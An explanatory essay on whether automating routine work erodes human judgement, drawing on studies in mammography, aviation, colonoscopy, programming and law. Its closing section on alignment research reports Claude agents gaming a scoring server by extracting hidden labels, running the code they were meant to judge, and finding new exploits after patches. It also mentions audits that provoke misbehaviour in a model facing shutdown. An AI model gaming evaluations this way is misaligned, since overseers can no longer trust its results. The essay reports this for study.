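Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, studied 114,229 mammograms that radiologists at one American centre had already read. They had an AI model score each mammogram, then worked out what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the low-scoring ones. At one of their two thresholds, the AI would have removed three-quarters of the examinations. Because radiologists had read every mammogram without AI sorting, any difference between the removed and remaining examinations is purely a selection effect. The percentages below are calculated from the counts they report.

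| | All examinations | Those the AI would remove | Those left for radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 114,229 | 85,220 | 29,009 |
| Healthy women called back for tests | 8.1% | 6.8% | 11.9% |
| Cancers missed by radiologists | 17.1% | 36.8% | 10.3% |

The remaining healthy women were harder to judge, as expected, but the remaining cancers were easier. Radiologists had missed more than a third of the cancers among the cases the AI had classified as safe, presumably because those cancers hardly showed on the image. So cases that are easy for a machine to clear aren't necessarily easy for people, and the invented example, in which they were, was too simple.

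The example's warning about the harm done by different errors is better supported. If the AI removed three-quarters of the work and radiologists read the rest as before, total errors would fall from 9,324 to 3,662, because thousands of healthy women would avoid needless tests. But missed cancers would nearly double, from 148 to 289. This is a good trade only if one missed cancer is no worse than about 41 false alarms.

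Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists might read the remaining images better than before. But at this threshold, better reading could not make up for the loss, because the AI would discard 141 cancers that radiologists had caught and leave only 66 that they had missed. With a more cautious threshold, which removes 36 per cent of examinations, the AI would discard 30 such cancers and leave 129 that radiologists had missed. Radiologists would then have to find 23 per cent of those 129 to make up for the 30 discarded. Bernstein and colleagues use 30 per cent as an illustration and stress that nobody knows the true figure.

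Sorting also raises the average time people need for the cases left to them. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the reading times of radiologists* (2023) covers 11 radiologists and 18,680 chest X-rays. For two months AI software analysed the images, but the radiologists couldn't see its results. They spent an average of 13.1 seconds on images in which the AI found nothing and 18.4 seconds on the others, or 14.8 seconds overall. Because the results were hidden, this difference reflects which images were in each group, not help from the AI. If a hospital removed the first group of images and kept its old target for images per hour, radiologists would have to do about 24 per cent more work each hour.

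Automated sorting can also put many cases in the wrong pile. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* (2024) reports a study of two Dutch hospitals in which AI software, on its manufacturer's recommended setting, labelled 753 chest X-rays as normal. Of these, 311 were abnormal by the study's reference standard, though abnormal findings on a chest X-ray range from old scars to tumours. On a stricter setting, the software labelled 314 as normal, of which 60 were abnormal, but this cut the total workload by 15 per cent instead of 36.

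### The same images on a different list

None of this shows how people behave once the easy cases are gone. To find out, researchers need to put the same images on different lists.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a Boston hospital, slowly enough that cancer remained rare, at about 1 per cent of cases. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the inserted cancers. Months later, six of them read all 100 mammograms in a single session, where half the cases were cancer, and missed 12 per cent. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed during ordinary work.

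The radiologists did better on the cancers without the mass of normal images, which is the reverse of a dependence effect. Evans and colleagues explain that when almost everything is normal, people want more evidence before they call something abnormal, and they stop searching sooner. The comparison is imperfect because the first readings were part of real clinical work and the second took place in a laboratory. Evans and colleagues doubt that motivation explains the result, because people should try harder when they believe there is a patient.

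The improvement has a drawback, which is clearer in a Swedish study. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read old mammograms from 379 women with cancer and 379 healthy women, without telling the radiologists what proportion had cancer.

| | Cancers found (of 379) | Healthy women called back (of 379) |
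|---|---|---|
| Original screening, cancer rare | 232 | 6 |
| Study, half the cases cancer | 307 | 124 |
| Study, with AI advice | 284 | 53 |

The study radiologists found 75 more cancers and raised 118 more false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually realized how common cancer was and unintentionally became more willing to call women back. Advice from an AI system set up for ordinary screening partly reversed this shift. Some of the difference may have other causes, because the study radiologists were not the original readers and lacked the earlier images and patient histories that help radiologists recognize harmless abnormalities.

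Together, the two studies suggest that removing normal cases changes how readily people raise an alarm. They are weaker evidence that people become better or worse at telling cancerous cases from healthy ones. Evans and colleagues cite laboratory work by Gur and others in which that ability did not change with the proportion of cancers. Whether the shift is welcome depends on how much harm a missed cancer does compared with a false alarm, and in screening it may well be welcome.

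The shift would probably be smaller in practice. In the simulation by Bernstein and colleagues, removing three-quarters of the examinations raised the share with cancer among those remaining from 0.8 to 2.2 per cent, far below half.

Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise this concern about radiology in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, which discusses letting AI report normal chest X-rays in Britain with no radiologist involved. The law there does not currently allow this. The remaining images would be more complex, which could tire radiologists and lead to errors. Radiologists who rarely saw a normal chest X-ray might lose confidence in calling one normal, and trainees would have fewer normal images to learn from. The more complex workload is a selection effect and the loss of confidence is a dependence effect, but the paper only argues that these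 effects could occur and measures neither.

Some of its other figures make the second worry less pressing. Nash and colleagues report that when AI systems are set to miss almost no abnormalities, they correctly clear only 28 to 67 per cent of normal chest images. Radiologists would therefore still see between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal images, although these would be the more unusual-looking ones.

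### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested sorting on real patients by randomly assigning nearly 106,000 Swedish women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. These radiologists saw the scores, and for scores of 8 and above they also saw marks on suspicious areas.

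*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reported on the first 80,000 women. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44 per cent fewer than the control group's 83,231. Radiologists found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, and 1.5 per cent of the women in each group had a false alarm. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) gives the later figures for all participants, which were 6.4 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without.

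A screening programme could find more cancers and still miss the dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, which meets the trial's standard for AI-supported screening being no worse. Radiologists caught 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without it, and were equally good at clearing healthy women.

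So people did not do worse overall when AI took away much of their routine reading. This is good evidence against a large and immediate dependence effect in breast screening, but it leaves much unresolved. A radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI mostly replaced the second reading of low-risk ones. Excluding the meetings where radiologists discuss doubtful cases, examinations with the top risk score rose only from about 7 to about 13 per cent of readings in the interim counts. The radiologists also had the AI's help with those examinations. Lång and colleagues hoped the scores would make readers more suspicious of high-risk images and less suspicious of low-risk ones. The AI's help could therefore have outweighed some harm from reading a larger share of high-risk examinations.

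The trial also could not isolate the selection effect. The AI did not score the control group's mammograms, so there was no matching set of high-risk cases to compare. Amerigo Allegretto reported in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* (2026) that Lång's team is now scoring those mammograms. This will show how radiologists performed on similar cases under the two procedures, though any difference will still include the effect of the AI's marks.

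The trial would not have detected a slower kind of dependence, in which radiologists' judgement declines over months of reading with AI. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so the same people worked in both groups. This made the comparison fairer, but any such decline would have affected the control group too.

The 44 per cent also refers to readings, and nobody measured the hours. If high-risk images take longer to read, the saving in time was smaller. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (2026), a Norwegian study, found that even halving the number of readings would have only a low to moderate effect on radiologists' total workload, because screening images take 30 to 60 seconds each and breast radiologists have many other tasks. In such a job, the easy cases can be automated without leaving anyone with only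 hard cases all day.

### Harder work and better pay

Automation left Bainbridge's operators with a worse job, but it can also make a job both harder and better. In *Expertise* (2025), the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson argue that the effect of automation on an occupation depends on which of its tasks are automated. Automating the expert tasks lets more people do what remains, so wages fall and employment grows. Automating the inexpert tasks leaves a job that demands more expertise, so fewer people qualify for it and those who do earn more.

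Autor and Thompson's leading example is a pair of office jobs that computers changed. Computers took over accounting clerks' routine calculation and record-keeping, leaving them the problems that took some knowledge to resolve. There are now fewer accounting clerks, and their wages have risen. Inventory clerks lost much of the work that had required skill, and their numbers grew while their wages fell. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across occupations over four decades. They measured expertise by the wording of job descriptions, on the theory that specialized tasks need rarer words.

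In their terms, the selection effect can be a promotion. The person in the invented example who now gets 20 per cent of cases wrong is doing work that few others could do, and may earn more for it. But the work would employ fewer people. If a hard case takes twice as long as an easy one, the 200 hard cases were a third of the original work, so a team of six would shrink to two unless demand grows.

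Autor and Thompson's results do not rule out a dependence effect, because wages measure how scarce a skill is, not how well people exercise it. An accounting clerk could earn more than a predecessor who entered every figure by hand and still be worse at finding a discrepancy. Autor and Thompson also analyze who is qualified for the remaining job, and the inexpert tasks that disappeared may have been the ones beginners used to do.

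## How routine work keeps up and builds judgement

Routine work may support hard judgement in four ways. It keeps people in practice, gives them a current picture of the situation, and shows them what normal looks like, as discussed in connection with the dependence effect. It also trains newcomers, who do easy cases before anyone trusts them with hard ones.

People can lose one of these and keep the others. A doctor who comes back from a year's leave may be clumsy with a needle and won't know any of the patients on the ward, but will still recognize a healthy heartbeat. A student who has spent all week on the ward knows every patient but can do very little for them. The remedies differ too. An afternoon on a simulator might restore the doctor's skill with a needle, but it wouldn't teach the doctor anything about the patients now on the ward.

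### Use and feedback

Fitts and his colleagues had warned that people lose skills they seldom use, and Bainbridge explained how this might happen in a control room. An experienced operator moves a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments. An inexperienced operator overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After a long spell of monitoring, a formerly experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. When the output swings, the operator then can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy control.

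Knowledge also fades, because people retrieve quickly only what they use often. Bainbridge gives the example of a school subject that someone once passed an exam in and hasn't thought about since. She thought people need to use their knowledge of a process and get feedback on whether it worked. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom, without practical exercises, probably won't understand much of it, because they have no framework to fit it into. They won't remember much of it either, because they never connected it with the job.

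This led her to worry about the next generation of operators. Former manual operators were monitoring the automated plants of the early 1980s, and she reported some concern that these plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. If so, a company could automate its routine work and see no harm for years, until its former manual operators retired.

### Sixteen airline pilots

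In 2014, the NASA psychologist Stephen Casner and three colleagues tested how well such skills last in 16 airline pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, mostly in highly automated aircraft. In a simulator, each flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (abandoning the landing and climbing away) with different parts of the automation switched off. The copilot, who worked for the experimenters, carried out orders but never pointed out mistakes.

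All 16 pilots had learned to fly by hand using only the basic instruments, but only two still practised this even occasionally. Most of them did it well anyway. On the arrival, they strayed off course in one of 48 assignments. They were a little rusty, especially at holding speed during the missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one hand-flown condition.

The 16 pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. The older method uses radio beacons, and the pilot has to keep track of where the aircraft is and set up each new leg of the route. None of them still practised it. Nearly all could operate the equipment, but only one completed all three phases without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Four read a lower altitude off their charts,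 said it aloud, and then didn't descend to it.

The experimenters also made instruments fail, after disabling the system that would have announced the failure. In 47 of 48 cases the pilots said that something was wrong. But about a third of them didn't check a faulty altimeter or heading indicator against the others in the cockpit, and 12 of the 16 followed the faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots flew until the stall warning went off, and eight set it off four times or more.

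Bainbridge had expected physical skills, particularly fine timing, to deteriorate, but the pilots retained their manual skills better than their ability to keep track of the flight. An experiment in 1971 had found the same pattern in pilots who had not flown for four months. People seem to keep a well-learned physical skill for a long time, while the mental work of following a procedure and diagnosing a fault needs more frequent practice.

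Casner and his colleagues did not test these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, or compare them with pilots who had kept navigating by hand. Some of the pilots may never have been very good at it, but all of them reported considerable training in it, so forgetting is the more likely explanation.

### A picture that someone has to keep building

The navigation errors had more to do with pilots' mental picture of their situation than with how they handled the controls. Casner told Inside Science, "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it", and called this intellectual work.

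Bainbridge had described such a picture as containing the results of predictions and decisions the operator has already made while running the plant, including what they intend to do next, rather than the plant's readings. A colleague can't pass all of this on in a summary, because much of it comes from having done the work.

Lacking a picture of the situation is different from having lost the habit of building one. Someone who walks into a control room in the middle of an emergency lacks the picture but could acquire it in half an hour. Casner's pilots had every opportunity to build it, since they were navigating the aircraft themselves, yet many still lost track. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. The pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time with the flight computer on, compared with 5 per cent when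 they navigated without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56).

Casner and his colleagues suspect that the pilots who made more errors got out of practice because they stopped following the flight while the computer was flying. The same correlation would appear if weaker pilots found it harder to concentrate. But if the researchers are right, supervising a machine can maintain some of the skill of doing the work, as long as the supervisor follows along, which automation is supposed to free pilots to do.

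Losing track of a system's current state matters less when there is time to work it out again. An accident investigator, for example, can spend a month reading the records. Bainbridge ended her paper by observing that people can be impressive problem solvers when they work without time pressure.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Hospitals judge endoscopists partly by the share of patients in whom they find at least one adenoma. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in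 roughly the three months before and after the AI was introduced.

The 19 endoscopists had nearly 28 years' experience on average. Before the AI arrived, they found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). At the old rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

This looks like a skill fading from disuse, but the study was observational and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, or from about 42 to 73 per endoscopist in each three-month period. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical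 AI, suggests that the endoscopists may have been tired or short of time. About 73 examinations in three months does not sound exhausting, but nobody recorded how long the endoscopists spent looking.

The mix of patients may also have changed. The decline remained after adjusting for age and sex, but the researchers did not know why 37 per cent of the patients had come. The largest fall was at the centre that started with the highest detection rate, so some fall there was likely by chance.

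Randomized trials had found that AI raises adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points, yet the Polish endoscopists found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients when the AI was on, no better than before they had it. Perhaps they had become worse at finding adenomas and the AI made up part of the loss, or perhaps fewer of the later patients had adenomas.

Osmani also doubts that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe one such change. Endoscopists who trust the AI to spot growths may search each image less closely and put more effort into exposing hidden parts of the bowel. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

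One way to tell a changed habit from a lost skill is to take the AI away altogether and see whether detection recovers. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, with 13 Norwegian endoscopists and 5,013 examinations. Each endoscopist worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 millimetres.

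| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, so any decline there may have been temporary. This is weak evidence for the explanation from habit. The Norwegian results are compatible with a fall in the experienced group's rate to about 23 per cent, nearly as large a drop as the Polish one. The inexperienced endoscopists gained about 17 months of experience between the first and last phases, so their steady results could mean that the AI kept them from improving. Some of them also did very few examinations in the last phase.

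Sánchez reviewed the medical evidence in 2026 and concluded that it does not establish how large or lasting such effects are. The colonoscopy findings are a reason to measure unaided performance, but it would be a mistake to cite the six-point fall as the known effect of working with AI.

### Knowing what normal looks like

There is less evidence about how routine work affects people's sense of what is normal. Bainbridge argued that people who monitor a process must know how it should behave. This is fairly simple when a reading should stay within fixed limits, but harder in a process like making a batch of chemicals, where the operator must know how the readings should change over time to notice when they don't. She thought manual operators would notice odd behaviour in the readings they used for their work, but might be as poor as anyone at noticing it in other readings.

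The radiologists in the mammogram experiments showed little sign of becoming worse at telling cancerous images from healthy ones when they read fewer normal images. But they had already seen a great many normal mammograms, so the experiments suggest only that people can go without normal cases for a while after years of seeing them. The experiments didn't test whether people can learn to recognise cancer without first seeing plenty of healthy tissue.

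Casner's pilots also kept at least enough of this sense to notice almost every time that something was wrong. They had trouble working out what it was and what to do about it. So a test that measured only whether people notice abnormal cases could miss a serious loss of judgement.

AI may make people less attentive to what is normal while they are using it. Another letter about the Polish study, by Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov, cites an eye-tracking experiment in which endoscopists using AI moved their eyes less over the bowel lining and more often mistook normal lining for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who wait for the AI to mark possible polyps may never learn to search properly.

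### Trainees whose help nobody needs

A newcomer's routine work can disappear even if no machine takes it over. In 2019, Matthew Beane, who studies how people learn at work, described this happening to surgical trainees. In a conventional open operation, the senior surgeon needs another pair of hands, so the trainee helps throughout and does more as they improve. A surgical robot lets one surgeon control the instruments from a console. As Yao (2026) summarizes in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, senior surgeons then needed the trainees less, and the approved ways of learning surgery stopped working.

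Some trainees found other ways to learn. They specialized in robotic surgery early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed with simulators and recordings, or operated with less supervision than they were supposed to have. These methods worked for some, which shows that the old apprenticeship was not the only way to become skilled. But trainees had to find these methods for themselves, and most did not. The assistant air traffic controllers in the 1951 report had similarly stopped learning when new equipment kept them from seeing the controller's work.

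Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) extends Bainbridge's worry about later generations to AI. It argues that today's productivity gains come mainly from experts who developed their judgement before AI, while firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would replace them. This is plausible, but it is still a forecast, and testing it means looking at what people learn when AI does their beginner's work.

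### Learning a new programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized experiment on this at the AI company Anthropic. They gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half could consult an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. All then took a quiz without AI on the library's concepts, reading code and finding errors in it.

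The programmers with AI averaged 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on the questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Anthropic reports average scores of 50 per cent with AI and 67 per cent without.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the programmers at work and sorted those with AI by how they used it.

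| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Kept asking it to find or check errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
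| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

People in the last three rows did about as well as the programmers without AI, or better. Two people could have the machine write the same code and learn very different amounts, depending on whether they then tried to understand it. People who gave the machine their errors to fix scored worst, although they also took the longest.

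But the groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked for explanations may already have been more curious or more able, so the table doesn't show that telling everyone to ask for explanations would work. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody tested whether the difference lasted. People used GPT-4o in a chat window, and Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents that write code with little prompting, because some people learned while working out what to ask.

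People asked to practise without AI may use it anyway. In the researchers' pilot studies, about a third of the programmers on one recruitment platform used AI after being told not to, and a quarter still did after firmer instructions.

Yao looked at learning over a longer period, using the records of 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, between 2018 and 2025. Yao could not see who used AI, so inferred it from signs such as solving more problems at the first attempt. After the release of ChatGPT, people with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but the difference was modest. Each standard deviation increase in these signs was associated with a rating gain that was smaller by about 6 per cent of the average gain. People who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI showed no clear slowdown. In one of these contests, those who had started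 in the AI era and moved further towards AI-style practice did somewhat better.

Yao's explanation is that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to support practice, and the qualifying rounds admit mostly the second group. The data fit this, but the signs of AI use are also signs of programming skill, so it is hard to separate AI use from skill.

### Lawyers, seniors and beginners

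Newer trials in law suggest that using AI does not always weaken people's skills. David Autor, one of the two economists who studied accounting and inventory clerks, worked with colleagues on a three-month trial with patent lawyers. It covered 133 lawyers at 11 firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. Lawyers given AI wrote better drafts with it, and in a later task without AI they still did better on average than lawyers who had never had it.

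The senior lawyers had the lasting advantage, scoring 0.45 standard deviations above the comparison group. That would put a typical senior with AI experience ahead of about two-thirds of those without it. Yao reports that the juniors showed no average gain, but that more of them did either well or badly than in the comparison group. Autor and colleagues interpret this as AI speeding up learning for some juniors and replacing it for others. According to the trial's registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, the AI group was twice the size of the other partly to serve Google's goals for gaining users, which is a reason to want someone else to repeat the trial.

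Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports on a University of Minnesota experiment in which some students used AI to summarize legal sources at the start of a project. These students outperformed the others on a later task done without AI, although the researchers had expected them to understand the law less well. When everyone then used AI to revise their work, weak memos improved and strong ones got worse. Minnesota Law Magazine's *Research Insights* (2026) notes that the tasks were more structured than much legal work and that the effects of relying on AI for longer are unknown.

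In school mathematics, a chatbot's effect on examination marks depended on its design. Yao describes an experiment in which an ordinary chatbot raised pupils' marks in practice by 48 per cent but lowered their marks in an examination without AI by 17 per cent. A version that gave hints also raised practice marks, but did not lower examination marks.

Whether learners still had to think about the material may explain why these results differ. The law students had better summaries to think with, while the pupils with the ordinary chatbot could copy answers. Seniors may have gained more because they could tell what was worth copying. If so, leftover allocation is riskier for beginners than any of these arrangements, because they neither do the routine work nor look at how the machine did it.

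### When experience teaches

Many people do the same work for decades without improving, so routine work is not always good for judgement. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to explain when experience produces sound intuition. Kahneman was known for studying experts' errors and Klein for studying their successes, but they found that they largely agreed.

They proposed two conditions. The environment must be regular enough for the available signs to predict what will happen, and people must have practised long enough, with good feedback, to learn those signs. Chess players and firefighters can meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead generally don't, however long they have done it. Confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound, because people can feel sure of one even when they had no chance to learn the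 signs.

Colonoscopy shows what can happen when feedback is poor, because endoscopists usually don't find out when they miss a polyp. In all three phases of the Norwegian study, the inexperienced endoscopists found polyps in more patients than the experienced ones did. The two groups' patients differed somewhat, and beginners may overestimate a polyp's size. But Pedersen and colleagues also cite work in which trainees found more adenomas than consultants, and stopped improving after their first 300 examinations. After that, more routine work might have kept up their skill but apparently didn't add to it.

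So removing routine work does little harm to judgement if the work never gave useful feedback. If the hard decisions concern something irregular, such as the state of politics in twenty years, routine work could not have prepared anyone to make them by intuition. People would have to reason through them instead, which Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't rule out.

The easy cases in routine work often give better feedback than hard ones, because somebody can check the answer. A young doctor soon learns whether a patient's cold has cleared up, but may never learn whether a diagnosis of a rare disease was right. Perhaps people develop their judgement on cases like the cold and then use it on cases nobody can check. This works only if what they learn from easy cases carries over to hard ones.

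### From easy cases to hard ones

Most of the studies above tested people at the work the machine had taken over, or at very similar work. The Polish endoscopists searched for adenomas without AI, and the pilots navigated without the flight computer. If the machine is reliable, an employer might not mind that people have become worse at the work it does. A critic of leftover allocation would also have to show that automating this work makes people worse at the different, harder work that remains.

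Psychologists have long found that practice at one task helps surprisingly little with another. In 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth reported that people who had practised estimating the areas of rectangles improved much less at estimating the areas of other shapes. In 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak showed that people often fail to apply a solution they have just read to a similar problem. Their participants read a story about a general who divides an army into small groups that approach a fortress along different roads. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Most participants found this answer once the experimenters told them the story was relevant, but only a minority found it without the hint.

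Seven of the 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines, but they handled the three failures no better than the rest. Casner and his colleagues suspect that pilots learn little beyond the few familiar failures their airlines rehearse. Bainbridge cites similar research on plant operators, in which learning to recognize particular faults did not prepare them for unknown ones.

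Practice at one task does help with another when the two have a lot in common. Yao mentions a study in which players who trained with chess computers gained about 11 rating points a year, mostly among the weaker players. They then played the same game against people, so the training was very close to the task it prepared them for. Similarly, a doctor who treats colds practises listening to chests, which helps in finding pneumonia. But treating colds is of little help in deciding whether a patient with a failing heart should have an operation.

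This weakens the general claim that easy work prepares people for hard work, but the claim may still hold in many particular cases. It also affects the proposed substitutes, because if working through simple cases doesn't help people with an unfamiliar problem, practising simple cases in a simulator won't either.

### When the claim holds

Whether removing routine work harms the remaining judgements depends on which of routine work's four contributions they need. Practice matters if the hard task uses the same skill as the routine one and that skill fades quickly. On Casner's evidence, skill at keeping track and diagnosing fades more than skill at handling the controls. Knowing the current situation matters if people must act before they have time to catch up by reading or asking. Learning what is normal matters most for people who haven't yet learned it and who must recognize problems that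 nobody can define well enough for an alarm.

Newcomers need routine work to build judgement only if it gives them feedback on something regular enough to learn and they have no other good way to get that feedback. Simulators, old cases and AI that explains its work could all provide it. People also have to pay attention while they do the work. A programmer who pastes in a machine's answer completes the task but may learn little more than someone who was never given it.

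The test described earlier for a dependence effect can show whether existing staff are out of practice or have lost track of the current situation. Because these staff learned the job before the machine arrived, the test can't show how newcomers are affected. To find that out, an employer would have to compare people who trained with the routine work and people who trained without it, and wait long enough for both groups to face the hard decisions.

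## What alignment researchers have handed to AI

Alignment researchers handed much of their routine work to AI during 2025. Jan Leike, who proposed the plan in a 2022 essay, now works at Anthropic. Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) lists what the company's model Claude took over in about a year. At the start of 2025, people still wrote most research code by hand. By early 2026, Claude wrote almost all of it and did most of the transcript reading. It could also carry out standard procedures mostly by itself, such as collecting a model's answers, running evaluations, and training a model on examples of good behaviour.

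Researchers had also begun using Claude to audit models. They give an auditing agent a scenario to investigate, such as one in which the model under test is about to be shut down. The agent then tries to provoke that model into misbehaving, and another model grades the conversation. Leike calls this very imperfect, but the best measure of alignment Anthropic has.

In the invented six-step evaluation, the machine wrote the code, ran the test and read the transcripts under the leftover rule. Anthropic had given Claude most of those three steps. The economic rule would have led to the same division, and so would the comparison rule if Claude reads transcripts better than people do, though Leike doesn't say whether it does.

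Researchers had handed over some of the thinking too. Claude had been passing the alignment team's brainstorming interview since a model released early in 2025, although proposing ideas in an interview is easier than deciding which ones deserve six months of work. A reader commented under the essay that a model writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgements, such as what to plot and which patterns to flag. If so, researchers who delegate the coding also delegate some judgement.

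Leike also mentions an informal poll from around November 2025, in which alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI tools. That is less than one might expect if Claude was writing nearly all the code. Perhaps checking the code took a lot of time, or writing code had never been most of the job. Managers may also dislike giving up staff.

### Nine agents and a weak teacher

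In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme reported a more ambitious experiment in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave AI agents an open research problem and left them to work on it.

The problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, simulates people supervising AI systems more capable than they are. A small model takes the human's place as teacher and labels a set of examples, making many mistakes. A larger model then trains on these labels. In the worst case it only learns to reproduce the teacher's mistakes, but with a good training method it might infer what the teacher was trying to do and do it better. In the main task, the models judged which of two chatbot answers was better.

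The score is the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovers:

score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy of the same student trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the student would reach 80 per cent with correct labels. A method that gets the student to 70 per cent scores 0.5.

Before the agents started, people chose the problem, which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes as unusually well suited to automation because it has one objective measure of success. They also picked the two models and built datasets for chat, mathematics and programming. They tried to remove shortcuts from the datasets, for example by giving hard programming questions as many correct solutions as easy ones, so that a model couldn't guess from difficulty alone. They put the correct labels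 on a separate server that returned only a score, and gave each of nine Claude agents a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for studying a model's internal workings.

The agents did everything else. They proposed ideas, wrote the code, trained models, analysed the results, and posted their findings on a forum the other agents could read.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four known methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. The comparison was uneven because the two researchers put in only about 112 hours, assuming eight-hour days, and weren't inventing new methods. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked to the scoring server, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test.

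The methods' results elsewhere are more informative. The best one scored 0.94 on the mathematics data and 0.47 on the programming data, about twice the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. Wen and colleagues then tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. That method had scored 0.78 on the original task, but here the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences too crudely, and they warn that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they are given.

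### Cheating that nobody predicted

The agents also cheated. On the mathematics data, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and always chose that answer. On the programming data, agents ran the programs they were supposed to be judging. Some agents worked out the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose or fell.

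Wen and colleagues had not predicted these tricks. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones. No practical limit on the number of submissions helped, because the agents used their submissions more carefully and still cheated. The team disqualified the cheating entries it caught, and concluded that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can safely optimize.

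Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, disagreed in the newsletter Import AI (2026), writing that people's only meaningful role had been to propose research directions. He overlooks the people who built the datasets and threw out the fraudulent results, without whom a score of 0.97 would mean little.

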